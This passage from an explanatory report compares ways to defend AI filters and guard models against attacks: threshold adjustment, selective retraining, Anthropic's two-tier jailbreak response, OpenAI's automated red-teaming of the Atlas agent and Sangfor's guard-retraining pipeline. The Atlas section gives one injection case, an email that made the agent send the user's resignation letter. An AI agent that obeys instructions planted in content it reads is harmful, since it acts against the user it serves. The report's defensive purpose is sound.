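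The AgentDyn figures are noisy. A looser threshold deletes fewer sentences, so the agent should complete more tasks, but the share it completed fell from 36.7% to 23.3%. The original detector's result may have been due to chance. The comparison also covers only three thresholds, none of them extreme.

The best setting varied with the kind of work. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, retraining the detector against artificial changes to its numerical inputs cut successful attacks to 6.3% at the 1% setting, compared with 14.3% at the 0.1% setting, with almost no loss of useful work. In its travel tasks, the same change cut completed tasks from 55% to 27%, while successful attacks fell only from 3.7% to 3.3%. An operator who serves several kinds of customer may therefore want to retrain for only some of them.

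### Retraining on a few chosen examples

Retraining takes fewer resources if the operator updates only part of the model, using a small number of well-chosen examples. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this on a classifier of toxic comments. Their system watches several statistics and starts an update when any of them passes its threshold. On news-site comments from 2017, a general measure of change in the text was 0.08, far below its threshold of 0.30, but the share of toxic comments that the model missed had risen enough to start an update.

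Each update uses 800 examples. The target mix is 35% toxic comments that the model rated as harmless, 25% identity attacks that it missed, 25% harmless comments that it rated as toxic, and 15% comments that it was unsure about. The update trains a small set of added parameters and a final layer, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

On the 2017 comments, the share of toxic comments caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8%. The published figures imply that the share of harmless comments flagged stayed at about 21%, so this was a real improvement. On DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers, the share caught rose from 71.1% to 85.2%, but the share of harmless comments flagged also appears to have risen, from about 63% to 71%. Overall accuracy on DynaHate reached only 60%, compared with about 55% for labelling every comment as toxic.

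Part of the gain on DynaHate may have come from a new threshold. Xin and colleagues chose each updated model's threshold using recent data, but left the old model with a threshold chosen on older data. Changing the threshold is the easiest adjustment an operator could make, but they didn't test it on the old model.

Xin and colleagues also compared their selection with 800 random examples, half of them toxic, and report that the chosen examples worked better. The figures don't support a firm conclusion, because the models updated on random examples seem to have been tested on a different test set. Dividing the share of all comments that are toxic and missed by the miss rate gives the toxic share of the test set. For the 2017 comments, this is 50% for the old model and after updating on the chosen examples, but 33% after updating on the random ones. The DynaHate figures have a similar mismatch.

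The method also needs more than the 800 labels, because choosing toxic comments that the model missed requires knowing which comments are toxic. For DynaHate, the system had 3,000 labelled examples, half for choosing the threshold and half for selecting comments. At 200 labels a day, the filter's operator would need 15 days to collect that many.

### How companies combine the two

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes two tiers of response to jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic can often adjust the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs in 1 to 10 days. If an attack reveals a fundamental weakness, it may develop new defences, which takes weeks to months. The choice depends on whether the jailbreak is publicly known, how well it works across different questions without making the model's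 answers worse, and what each response would require and how that response would affect legitimate users.

The fast tier can involve training. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes using a language model to write many variants of a newly observed jailbreak, then training a classifier to block similar inputs. This method works better on jailbreaks that resemble the observed ones than on others. It leaves the main model unchanged, so an operator with a separate guard model often chooses between retraining the small guard and retraining the large model behind it.

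OpenAI also changes several layers at once. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had built systems to quickly detect and block attack campaigns against its Atlas browser while continuing longer-term work on the model's robustness. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an update two months later. OpenAI had trained a language model to attack the browser's agent, using a simulator to test and refine each attempt. In one case, this model planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation letter instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for.

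OpenAI trained the agent on the attacks that still worked and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also uses records of these attacks to improve its monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards around the model. The retraining began with attacks that OpenAI found itself, so the company didn't have to wait for an alarm. OpenAI gives no figures for how much each measure helped.

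Ming and colleagues' system, which the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026, takes about 16 hours to retrain a small guard: two for people to confirm the threat and gather examples, five to generate training data, three to check it and six to train the model on eight graphics processors. Some rounds need another eight hours of training. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours.

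The system releases a new version only if its F1 score is at least 95 (out of 100) on the new threat and hasn't fallen by more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the score is below 90, the system generates new data, and after a second failure a person takes over. Each round starts from the same base model with all the data kept so far, so the company can discard a bad version without affecting later ones. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language that the models writing the training data handled poorly.

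Retraining also reduced false alarms on prompts that use role-play. The old guardrail caught 97% of the harmful requests but flagged 67% of the harmless ones, while the retrained version caught 98% and flagged 2%. Loosening the old guardrail's threshold would have reduced false alarms too, but it would presumably have let through more harmful requests.

Ming and colleagues compared their full retraining with *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which makes a smaller update when its detector finds unfamiliar prompts. The smaller update was sometimes faster, but its final score was lower on all six threats they studied. On two of the six, the harmful requests looked like ordinary text, so the detector never triggered an update. In AdaptiveGuard's own tests, however, its updates did little damage to performance on ordinary prompts, with median F1 scores of 85% to 86%.

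If the filter's operator could retrain in a day for $3,000, they would have no reason to adjust first. Speed changes the decision less than price does. If retraining took one day but still cost $30,000, an attack would have to last about 20 days before retraining was cheaper than adjusting, compared with 28 days in the original example. If retraining cost $5,000 and took seven days, adjusting and then retraining would save money after about 11 days. However, Sangfor's 16 hours start only after someone has noticed the threat, and they don't include the work of building the system.

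### Which response fits which situation

The four-week limit in this table comes from the invented costs above, so an operator should recalculate it.

| What the operator finds | First response | When to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| The change is unconfirmed | Add a cheap, reversible rule and label a new sample | After the sample confirms the change, if the probability exceeds the cost ratio |
| The attack will probably end within four weeks | Adjust | Only if the adjustment fails or leaves most of the harm |
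| The attack will probably last longer | Adjust and start collecting examples | At once |
| Past campaigns were either short or long | Adjust | When the attack outlasts the short campaigns |
| The model catches the messages once a person removes the disguise | Remove the disguise automatically | If attackers change the disguise faster than the operator can write rules |
| The model misses even the undisguised messages | Use a stricter threshold if it lowers the total harm | As soon as there are enough labelled examples |
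| Hostile and legitimate inputs look the same | Add new information, such as the sender's history | Once the training data include that information |
| The adjustment is too slow or blocks too much legitimate mail | Apply it only to suspicious inputs | If the daily saving will repay the cost before the attack ends |
| A small guard model can be retrained within a day at little cost | Retrain the guard | Retrain the main model later, if the guard keeps failing |
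| Every available response would do more harm than the attack | Leave the filter alone and keep monitoring | If the harm grows or retraining becomes cheaper |
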